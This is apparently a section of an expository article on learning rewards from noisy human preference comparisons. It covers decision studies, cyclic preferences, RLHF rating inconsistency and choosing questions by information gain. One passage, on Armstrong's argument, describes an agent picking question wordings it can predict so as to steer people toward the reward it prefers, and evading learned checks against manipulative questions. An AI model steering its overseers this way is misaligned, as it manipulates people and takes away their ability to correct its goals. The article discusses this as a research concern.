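| Time saved in A+ | Improvement | A+ wins, if A and B tie | Undecided, if A and B tie | Odds for "incomparable" over "tie" after one undecided answer |
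|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.05 | 38% | 44% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1 second | 0.1 | 50% | 38% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 73% | 22% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 4 seconds | 0.4 | 95% | 4% | 11 to 1 |

An improvement the size of the threshold is therefore almost useless, and the agent needs one about four times as large to get strong evidence from a single answer. With β = 2, every improvement in the table would have to be five times as large. Odds of 11 to 1 would require an improvement of 2 points, which is twice the value of the coin.

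Making the improvement larger can also cause a problem, because a large enough improvement can decide even a hard comparison. In 1962 Robert Aumann modelled incomplete preferences as a set of utility functions, with a person preferring one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose a person's set puts the value of clip A anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the value of clip B at 1. A+ beats B under every function only if the improvement exceeds 0.5, and the same is true of B+ against A. For the careful viewer, an improvement of 0.4 is noticeable but too small to settle the comparison. For the viewer with β = 2, no size works, because even an improvement of 0.5, the largest that leaves the comparison unsettled, gives odds of only 1.2 to 1.

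### Noticing a difference and choosing to randomise

Even if a check shows that people prefer A+ to A, they may not notice the same difference between A+ and B. A two-second saving is easy to see between A and A+ because the two are otherwise nearly identical.

People can change their answers more often when options are hard to compare than when they are close in value. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between gambles that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In one question, the first gamble always paid 17 tokens and the second paid 17 or 18 with equal probability. The second paid half a token more on average, but only 6% of students changed their answer when the question was repeated. In four "hard" questions, neither gamble was obviously better. Between 39% and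 51% of students changed their answer on each, even though the average payments differed by up to 7.25 tokens.

A threshold model with one β and one δ for all questions cannot easily explain this. The difficulty of a comparison seems to depend on how unlike the options are, as well as on how far apart their values are. An agent that measures the threshold on similar clips will therefore tend to set it too low for clips A and B, and may conclude that the options cannot be compared when the person only failed to notice an improvement.

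Agranov and Ortoleva mainly wanted to find out why people change their answers. They first spread the repetitions of each question through the session without telling the students, and 90% changed at least one answer. Later they asked each question three times in a row and announced this in advance, but 71% still gave different answers to at least one question. Most of these students said in a questionnaire that they did this deliberately, often to spread their risk. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so students could not build a portfolio of gambles by varying their answers.

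The students could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin between the two gambles, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who finds two gambles exactly equal has no reason to pay for a coin flip. But a person may pay because they like the mixture better than either gamble alone, so paying does not show that the gambles are incomparable. In one model that fits the results, each person has several utility functions and values a gamble by the least favourable of them. Such a person can still rank every pair of gambles, despite having conflicting considerations.

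Later studies differ on the cause. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the switching and linked it to conflicts between prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, rather than to the difficulty of the task. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney) used an experiment to separate three explanations for why people choose mixtures, and found that random variation in choice explained far more of these choices than incomplete preferences did.

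### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, looked for incomplete preferences in another way, by letting people postpone choosing between a gamble and a sure amount until a later session, at a small cost. They concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. Someone who is exactly indifferent has little reason to pay to postpone, because they could take either option now and save the fee. But a person with a clear preference today might also pay if they expected to feel differently later. For this reason, Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the conclusion needs an extra assumption linking indecision to the wish to keep one's options open.

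Cettolin and Riedl's design works like a series of small-improvement tests. In each of the 21 rows of a table, participants chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and drawing a ball of their chosen colour won €15. They knew the number of balls of each colour in the first urn, which changed by five from one row to the next, but not the mixture in the second urn, which stayed the same throughout. They could instead choose "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then pick an urn for them. Anyone with a single estimate of the second urn's chances should choose this option at most once, because the first urn's chances change by five percentage points with each row.

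Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% chose it at least twice, mostly in consecutive rows. The researchers excluded 20 others who chose a clearly worse option in the first or last row, but including them gave qualitatively the same result.

To check whether people had overlooked five-point differences, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50 for a new group. In that group, 90% chose the indifference option at most once, which rules out a general inability to notice differences of that size. However, a sure payment is easier to value than an unknown urn, so the smallest difference people could notice could still have been larger in the first experiment.

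A third group could win €20 from the unknown urn instead of €15. If someone thinks the unknown urn's chance of winning could be anywhere between 33% and 47%, the higher prize should move their undecided answers to rows where the first urn is more likely to win. The answers shifted in this direction, and about 60% of participants chose the indifference option more than once.

Even if these preferences are incomplete, the cause is probably a missing fact, since participants did not know what was in the second urn. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people's values are unsettled. Some participants may also have liked the random device itself. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for randomness. According to *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen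 and Rigotti, 2022), it concluded that incomplete preferences explained some of the randomising and a liking for randomness explained the rest.

Nielsen and Rigotti's own experiment comes closest to the form of question an agent might use. They asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles whose payments depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know their ranking. An algorithm later used their answers to choose a gamble for them, and the researchers told them it would ignore every "don't know". People therefore had a reason to give that answer when they didn't want a choice to count as their preference.

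39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. When the researchers offered two identical gambles, 93% of people ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said "don't know", so most people could recognise an obvious tie. People also tended to say "don't know" about gambles that were further apart than those they called equal, which is hard to explain if "don't know" only means that the options are too similar to separate.

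Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether the indecision came from beliefs about the word or from people's taste for risk. Among those unsure of their estimate of the chance that the word was a verb, 43% said "don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% did. Most of the indecision therefore remained even when people knew the probability, which suggests that their taste for risk was unsettled. But people with all the facts may also say "don't know" because they find the sum hard to work out in their head.

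Even with separate buttons, people can report a tie when they don't know which option is better. In another version, 200 people compared two gambles that both paid $14 if the word was not a verb and paid different, undisclosed amounts if it was a verb. Although people did not know which gamble paid more, 51% ranked the two exactly the same and only 36% said "don't know". An agent would record many of these answers as ties. The small-improvement test might not correct them, because someone who expects the hidden amounts to be about equal should prefer a gamble with an extra dollar.

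The paper's finding that 98% of participants have incomplete preferences is much weaker evidence. Participants also answered the same questions without the "same" and "don't know" options. In 14% of the cases where they had named a winner before, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of, and they count them as such to reach 98%. But each person had named a winner about 44 times. If everyone had complete preferences and reversed 14% of their answers at random, about 99.9% would do so at least once.

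A better argument for their interpretation is that more people said "don't know" on the comparisons with more reversals, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles. But a question that is merely hard to work out would also produce more reversals and more "don't know" answers.

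## Updating when a person contradicts an earlier answer

When a person contradicts an earlier answer, the Boltzmann model simply subtracts. If the agent starts with even odds and β = 2, n answers of "A" and m answers of "B" give

odds for "coin" = exp(2 × (n − m))

If a person answers "A", "A", "B", the agent's odds for "coin" are 7.4 to 1, the same as if they had answered "A" once. The odds depend only on the difference between the number of "A" and "B" answers, not on their order or total, so ten "A" answers and nine "B" answers also give 7.4 to 1.

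That last result is suspect because the answers fit neither candidate. With β = 2, a person who wants the coin picks the wrong clip 12% of the time, and the chance of nine or more mistakes in 19 answers is about 1 in 7,000. A person who wants the right end would have had to make ten mistakes, which is even less likely. The formula doesn't detect this poor fit because it only compares the candidates with each other. An agent that estimates β along with the reward, as described earlier, is less prone to this overconfidence.

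### Mistakes that repeat

If a person's errors are independent, five "A" answers in a row give odds of about 22,000 to 1. But suppose the person misread the question as "Which clip is shorter?" and will misread it every time. After the first "A", the next four answers are certain to be "A" too, so they add no evidence, and all five together give the same odds as the first alone, 7.4 to 1.

Even a small chance of such a persistent error matters. The right-hand column of this table is based on a 10% chance that the person repeats their first answer every time, right or wrong, and a 90% chance that their errors are independent.

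| "A" answers in a row | Odds for "coin", independent errors | Odds with a 10% chance of pure repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 | 47 to 1 |
| 10 | 485 million to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 20 | over 10¹⁷ to 1 | 13 to 1 |

After the third or fourth answer, further agreement lowers the odds that the answer is correct. Someone whose errors were independent would make at least one mistake in 20 answers 92% of the time, so 20 matching answers suggest that the person is repeating a single answer.

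In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) work out what a learner can achieve when it cannot repeat a question. The learner gets one answer about each pair of n items that have a true order. Each answer is right with a probability above one half, and errors on different pairs are independent. The learner then looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers.

Choosing the order that best fits the answers cannot recover the true order when n is large, because each pair of neighbouring items is compared directly only once. But with high probability, every item is within a constant times log n places of its true position. Suppose that 12% of answers are wrong. One wrong answer is enough to swap two neighbours, but moving an item past ten others fits the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least five of those ten comparisons are wrong, which has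 a probability of 0.4%. If repeating a question produced fresh errors, the learner could recover the exact order by asking each question a number of times proportional to log n.

An agent that suspects persistent errors should therefore ask about new clips rather than repeat the old question. Answers about five different pairs of clips can give odds of 22,000 to 1, even if the person would repeat each answer forever. This works only if the errors on different pairs are independent. Someone who has misread "better" as "shorter" will do so for every pair, so the agent has to rephrase the question or ask someone else. Asking someone else doesn't help if the clips are too blurred for anyone to see the coin, and the second person may want something different from the first.

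### How often people reverse themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured reversals by repeatedly asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions came up in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repetition harder to notice. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which described the patients in more detail and asked each repeated question twice per session.

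A person's stability on a question is the share of their answers that match their more frequent answer. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on three questions where nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on three where people disagreed. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time.

Measuring consistency by how often a person gives the more common of their two answers makes people look more consistent than they are. The measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59% on average. If a person gives the same answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 24% of the time.

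The Boltzmann model with β = 2 also predicts a stability of 88% for clips A and B. But stability doesn't measure accuracy, because a person who misreads a question the same way every time has a stability of 100%.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight facts about each patient. They analysed answers from 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so least often when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient.

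Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of possible questions, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This small gap is weak evidence that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, whereas the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions. Even when the researchers used a fixed, error-free rule to answer the questions, models trained on separate sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having too few answers.

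In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained their reasoning aloud, including on two of the questions that had produced many reversals in the earlier work. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some of these said more information about the patients might change their answers.

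### Preferences that run in a circle

People can also contradict themselves without answering the same question twice, by preferring clip A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards fits such a cycle. The Boltzmann formula comes closest when all three clips have the same reward, which gives this cycle a probability of one in eight. An agent that uses the formula will therefore interpret even a firm cyclical preference as indifference.

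A single cycle is weak evidence that someone's preferences are cyclical. If the three clips are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to a person with β = 2, random errors will produce a cycle 13% of the time. Someone who is indifferent between all three will produce one 25% of the time. To rule out random errors, the experimenter has to repeat each question.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a decision rule that produces cycles. Suppose an employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than three points, the employer picks the one with the higher IQ, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose also that three applicants have IQs of 100, 103 and 106, and that those with higher IQs have less experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because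 of experience, but the third to the first because of intelligence.

Tversky built five gambles that might provoke the same behaviour, ranging in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles would look almost equally likely to win. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he kept the eight whose choices showed signs of a cycle. Each student then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

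Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, and five of these cycles were statistically significant. The first student chose each gamble over the next one down the list 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Afterwards, the students said they were almost certain that their preferences contained no cycles. Because Tversky had selected these students, the experiment shows that stable cycles can occur but not how common they are. The rule itself may not be rare, since Keswani and colleagues describe at least seven of their 20 interviewees as setting aside small differences between patients.

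Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), dispute this interpretation with the example of an academic adviser who meets her student in one of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks whichever place is closer. As a result, two-thirds of the time each, she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre. These preferences form a cycle when combined across days, although her ranking on any given day contains none.

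Varying preferences of this kind can't produce every pattern of choices. If a person has a proper ranking on every occasion, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly at the limit. Tversky's first student exceeds it, with 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15 for the first, fourth and fifth gambles, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many published data sets and an experiment of their own, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them.

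This shows that changing preferences without cycles could explain the adviser's choices, but a constant cyclical preference combined with mistakes could explain them too. A person who always had a cyclical preference but clicked the wrong option one time in three would choose in exactly the same proportions.

Some later evidence favours real cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries inspired by a mathematical paradox. Three gambles can illustrate the paradox, each with three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first; $1, $6 or $8 in the second; and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that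 cycles can be the most common pattern for their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on random choice without cyclical preferences.

The adviser's case is easier for an agent to handle than a real cycle of preferences. If the agent stores the day with each answer, it can find the rule behind her choices. From the totals alone, she would seem indifferent. If a person's preferences really do form a cycle, no single reward function is correct.

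### Four readings of a reversal

Suppose a person answers "A" in two sessions and "B" in a third. The agent can interpret the "B" in four ways, each of which gives different odds:

| Reading | What the agent does with the answers | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Keeps all three and counts them equally | 7.4 to 1 for "coin" |
| A considered change of mind | Keeps the "B" and discards the earlier answers | 7.4 to 1 for "right end" |
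| An effect of wording or order | Keeps all three but discounts answers that the wording favoured | 2.0 to 1 for "coin" |
| No prior preference | Discards all three | Even |

For the third row, the wording favours A in the first two sessions and B in the third, each time as strongly as a full point of reward would.

Accidental clicks are probably rare. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues made people confirm every choice, and people went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated question. Their answers to the three clear questions were also almost perfectly stable. On the contested questions, people took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice (on one question, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1), so haste is unlikely to explain those answers.

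Errors of judgement between close options are more plausible. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when they were estimated to value the two patients similarly (the gap between the two values had a correlation of 0.43 with stability). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger study, estimating the gap from each person's answers to other questions. The Boltzmann formula predicts this pattern, so simple counting is reasonable here.

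When a person has reconsidered, their recent answers should get more weight. Suppose that between sessions the person has a 5% chance of switching from one goal to the other, where the goals are the coin and the right end. With β = 2, the answers A, A, B then give odds of 1.7 to 1 that the person now wants the coin, while B, A, A gives 9.9 to 1. The plain formula gives 7.4 to 1 for both.

The most direct evidence that some reversals result from careful thought comes from the four interviewees who changed their opinions while reasoning aloud. The repeated surveys are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants, mainly those with the most stable decision rules or answers, tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. The agent should trust the later answers if these participants had worked out what mattered to them, but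 the earlier ones if they were tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers conclude that choices alone are often not enough to determine why a person changed, and that learners need people's reasons as well. An agent that notices a reversal could show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by.

Wording and order can change a person's answer even when the options stay the same. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people could choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, whereas choosing has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. An agent that asks one person to compare clips and another to score them could mistake this effect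 for a disagreement. Presentation order may also explain some of the reversals in the kidney studies, because the researchers changed it between repetitions.

If the agent knows how strongly a wording favours clip A, it can correct for this. For example, if β = 2 and the wording favours A as much as a full point of reward would, an answer of "A" is only weak evidence for "coin", being 1.96 times as probable under "coin" as under "right end". An answer of "B" goes against the wording and gives odds of about 28 to 1 for "right end". Without an estimate of the wording's effect, the agent can at least use both wordings equally often and check whether the answers differ.

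### Answers with no preference behind them

The fourth reading is that the person had no preference until someone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this is common in the ratings developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later.

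They divide answers into four types, each with its own treatment:

- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it, which the learner should exclude or give less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The learner should interpret it with caution and improve the question.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from a careless reading, so the remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
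- A genuine preference is one that the learner can use for training.

To see how often each type occurs, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

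These figures cover only answers already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gives people any basis for a preference. By that standard, an inconsistent answer about clips A and B would usually count as a constructed preference, because the person has real considerations to weigh, such as collecting the coin and finishing the level, even if they have never compared them before.

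In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the same person often rated how harmful similar requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons on those pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Because this rate comes from only three pairs, it could be quite different for other requests.

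Discarding inconsistent annotators can change the result. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings towards leniency, but the scale itself could explain part of the difference. A person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely differ from themselves by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering would then remove people with moderate views as well as people with no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves the rewards a system learns.

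One objection is that a richer noise model, with separate settings for each person and question, could account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types need different treatments, so placing them on a single scale of noisiness loses the distinction that matters. This is a good argument against using a single β for everything, but it is less convincing against an agent that gives each type its own answer model and uses Bayes' rule to infer the type. Such an agent would still need repeated or reworded questions to tell the types apart, and these consistency checks miss people who consistently understand a question in an unintended way. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every check.

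### When the agent can predict the answer

Wording effects are more serious when the agent chooses its own questions. Armstrong considers an agent that could ask either of two questions, whose answers would support very different rewards. If the agent can predict the answer to each, it is close to choosing its own reward, with people merely approving the choice.

The coin example shows how this could happen. Suppose one wording favours clip A as strongly as two points of reward would, and another favours clip B by the same amount. With β = 2 and even odds on the candidates, the agent can expect the answer "A" to the first wording 94% of the time. If its answer model ignores wording, an "A" raises the probability of "coin" to 0.881 and a "B" lowers it to 0.119. Picking the first wording therefore raises the probability the agent will assign to "coin" from 0.5 to an average of 0.83, while picking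 the second lowers it to an average of 0.17. An agent that finds running to the right easier than collecting coins would do better, by its own calculations, if it used the second wording.

An agent with a correct model of the wording gains nothing from this. Almost everyone answers "A" to the first wording, so an "A" gives odds of only 1.13 to 1 for "coin". The rare "B" is much stronger evidence the other way, so the agent's probability for "coin" still averages 0.5 whichever question it picks. But this protection assumes that the person already had a preference. If the person forms one while answering, the wording helps create the preference that the agent is supposed to discover, and there is no earlier preference to use in correcting the answer.

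Armstrong's remedy is to train the agent to prefer honest questions. People would give it example questions and answers, some labelled as manipulative, and it would choose questions that resemble the acceptable ones. It could also propose new examples for people to label, but it would have to do this without manipulating people too.

Armstrong expects the remedy to fail if the agent becomes capable enough. The agent could then find a question that gets any answer it likes and still meets its learned standard for acceptable questions. It could choose its requests for new labels in the same way, so people could no longer correct the standard by labelling more examples. Armstrong concludes that people would have nothing left to teach such an agent, because it would know that it could have got them to teach it the opposite. It would have to extend the reward by its own judgement, and he suggests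 adding extra caution to the result.

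## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

Questions take up people's time, so an agent should ask the ones from which it expects to learn most. The usual measure is information gain, the amount by which the answer will, on average, reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The unit is the bit. If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty about the answer is

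h(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use a version of information gain that is easier to calculate:

information gain = [agent's uncertainty about the answer] − [person's own uncertainty when answering]

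The agent computes the first term by averaging the probability of each answer over all the candidate rewards and then applying h. It computes the second by applying h under each candidate separately and then averaging the results. The difference is large when each candidate gives one answer a high probability but that answer varies between candidates.

Some earlier methods used only the first term. Houlsby and colleagues point out that such a method can keep asking about cases where the answers are mostly noise, because those answers are also unpredictable.

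### The coin question and a near tie

With β = 2 and even odds on "coin" and "right end", the agent thinks the person is equally likely to pick clip A or clip B, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either candidate, the person picks the better clip with probability 0.881, so the second term is h(0.881) = 0.53 bits. The information gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

If the rewards of two clips differ by only 0.1, again in opposite directions under the two candidates, the first term is still 1 bit, but the person picks the better clip with a probability of only 0.55. Since h(0.55) = 0.993, the information gain is 0.007 bits, about 1/66 of the gain from the coin question.

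An older score, volume removal, cannot tell these questions apart. The agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the answer but does not rescale the results to add up to 1. The score is the average amount of probability lost. For two options it equals

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the agent's own predictions. Both are 0.5 for each question, so each question scores 0.5.

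| Question | Agent's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A or clip B | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Two clips 0.1 apart | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| The same clip twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin at the right-hand end, or a fall into a pit | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |

The third row illustrates a theorem that Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019: a question whose options are all identical gets the highest possible volume-removal score, although its answer gives no information about the reward. Their proof uses a slightly different form of the score, which would give the coin question only 0.21 and the near tie 0.495, but identical options get the maximum in both forms. They suggest that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on a lower-scoring one.

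In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Volume removal halves the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question few people could answer reliably.

### Testing easy questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users in each. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in every task, whether or not the users could answer "about equal". The users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

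The researchers then recruited 15 people for two of the simulations, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a real robot arm that reached among obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 chosen using each of the two scores. The questions came in random order so that people could not tell which score had been used.

People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). After those two tasks, people compared the behaviour each method had learned from their answers and preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05). The researchers left the robot arm out of this comparison because working out its best movements would have required too much computation.

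These results are good evidence against volume removal, but volume removal is a weak baseline. In the simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. The participants had also ranked the relevant features of each task beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. People who have not yet thought about what they want may find the same questions harder.

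The agent's answer model also affects which questions it considers easy. If it assumes β = 10 instead of 2, it values the near tie at 0.16 bits instead of 0.007. An agent that overestimates people's reliability will therefore ask them harder questions, and it will also trust their answers too much.

### What information gain leaves out

Control questions have zero value when scored by information gain about the reward, as the last row of the table shows. This remains true when the agent doesn't know β. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the question about the pit provides 0.11 bits about β but none about the reward. An agent that looks only one question ahead will never ask it, even though knowing β would help it interpret every later answer. The designer has to schedule control questions separately or count information about β toward a question's score.

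Agents look only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that this shortcut was guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), says that choosing questions by information gain has no such guarantee, because the mathematical property the guarantee relies on doesn't carry over to questions that depend on earlier answers.

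A question can also reveal something about the reward without changing what the agent should do. Suppose the coin may be worth 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points and the agent loses 0.1 points for each second of delay. If every coin in the levels it will play takes a detour of less than five seconds, it should collect them all whichever value is right. An agent that chooses questions by information gain would still favour those that distinguish the three values.

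Ellis and colleagues replace information gain with a score for how closely the remaining candidates agree on something the designer cares about, such as how to rank behaviours in the setting where the agent will work. Once the candidates agree on that, further questions don't help. Their method did better than information gain in three tasks where the agent learned in one setting and worked in another. In one of them, the agent learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and then judged comments on a philosophy forum. All the answers came from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula, with β set so that about 95% of answers were correct.

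Another approach is to find two plausible rewards where mistaking one for the other would lead to much worse behaviour, then ask the person to compare the best behaviour under each. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for comparing such methods, note that this finds the best behaviour with fewer questions when the exact reward doesn't matter. For "coin" and "right end", the person would immediately be asked to compare clips A and B.

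### Do uncertain decisions reveal more?

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) argue that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than obvious ones, which seems to contradict the case for easy questions. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test for a dangerous disease, so we learn nothing about anyone's values from that decision. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the decision-maker weighs public health against personal freedom.

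In their setting, an observer watches someone make a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to quarantine a traveller who may be ill. Each decision has a correct answer that the decision-maker doesn't know. The decision-maker's preferences are described by one number c between 0 and 1, the penalty for quarantining a healthy person. The penalty for releasing a sick one is 1 − c. The best rule is to quarantine whenever the probability of illness is at least c, so the observer can estimate c by finding the probability at which the decisions switch from release to quarantine.

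To get within ε of c with a probability of at least 1 − ρ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/ρ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how common cases near the switching point are. If the probabilities of illness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 of c with 95% confidence. If cases near the switching point are ten times rarer, the observer needs ten times as many. And if every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

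This result assumes that the observer watches without choosing the cases, but knows how likely each case is and how likely illness is in each. It also assumes that the decision-maker minimises expected loss and makes no random errors. Laidlaw and Russell allow for people who ignore some of the information or give it the wrong weight, as a busy emergency doctor might. They consider this more realistic than random noise, since a doctor would not randomly leave some obvious heart attacks untreated.

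For the most part the two results don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. The official deciding about the traveller is unsure of a fact but may be quite sure what to do, while the person choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second knows all the facts but could easily pick either. In a clear-cut case, as with a control question, every candidate predicts the same answer, so the case is also worthless when measured by information gain.

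Suppose people playing CoinRun value the coin at 1 point and a fall into a pit at either −1 or −3 points, with equal probability. If a jump for the coin is certain to succeed, they should make it under both candidate rewards, so their choice provides no information. If the jump succeeds two times in three, its expected value is 1/3 of a point under the first candidate and −1/3 under the second, so they should jump only under the first. Their choice then provides one bit of information if they never err, but 0.08 bits if they choose noisily with β = 2.

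That drop from 1 bit to 0.08 is where the two papers differ. For a decision-maker who never errs, the cases closest to the switching point are the most useful, because they narrow down c. Under the Boltzmann formula, those cases are near ties, and people answer them almost at random. Information gain works under either assumption. Without errors its second term is zero, so it is highest for the question that splits the candidates most evenly, however close the options are.

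The kidney studies support the Boltzmann assumption, since people reversed themselves more often when they seemed to value the two patients similarly. But the participants were answering survey questions about imaginary patients. Laidlaw and Russell suspect that such questions give a biased picture of people's preferences and that real decisions would show them more accurately.

### A separate beta for each feature

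Agents often have some demonstrations before they ask their first question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* recommends this order because demonstrations give the agent a rough idea of the reward, and it can then choose questions that fill in the details.

But the rough idea may be misleading. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but ignore how close it gets to a bystander. The robot may then conclude that the distance doesn't matter, and waste its first questions undoing the mistake. Merker, Walker and Bobu try to prevent this in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026).

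Their method first diagnoses which features of the task the demonstrations taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats all weights for the neglected ones as equally plausible, and assumes that the weights for the irrelevant ones are near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it automatically asks about those.

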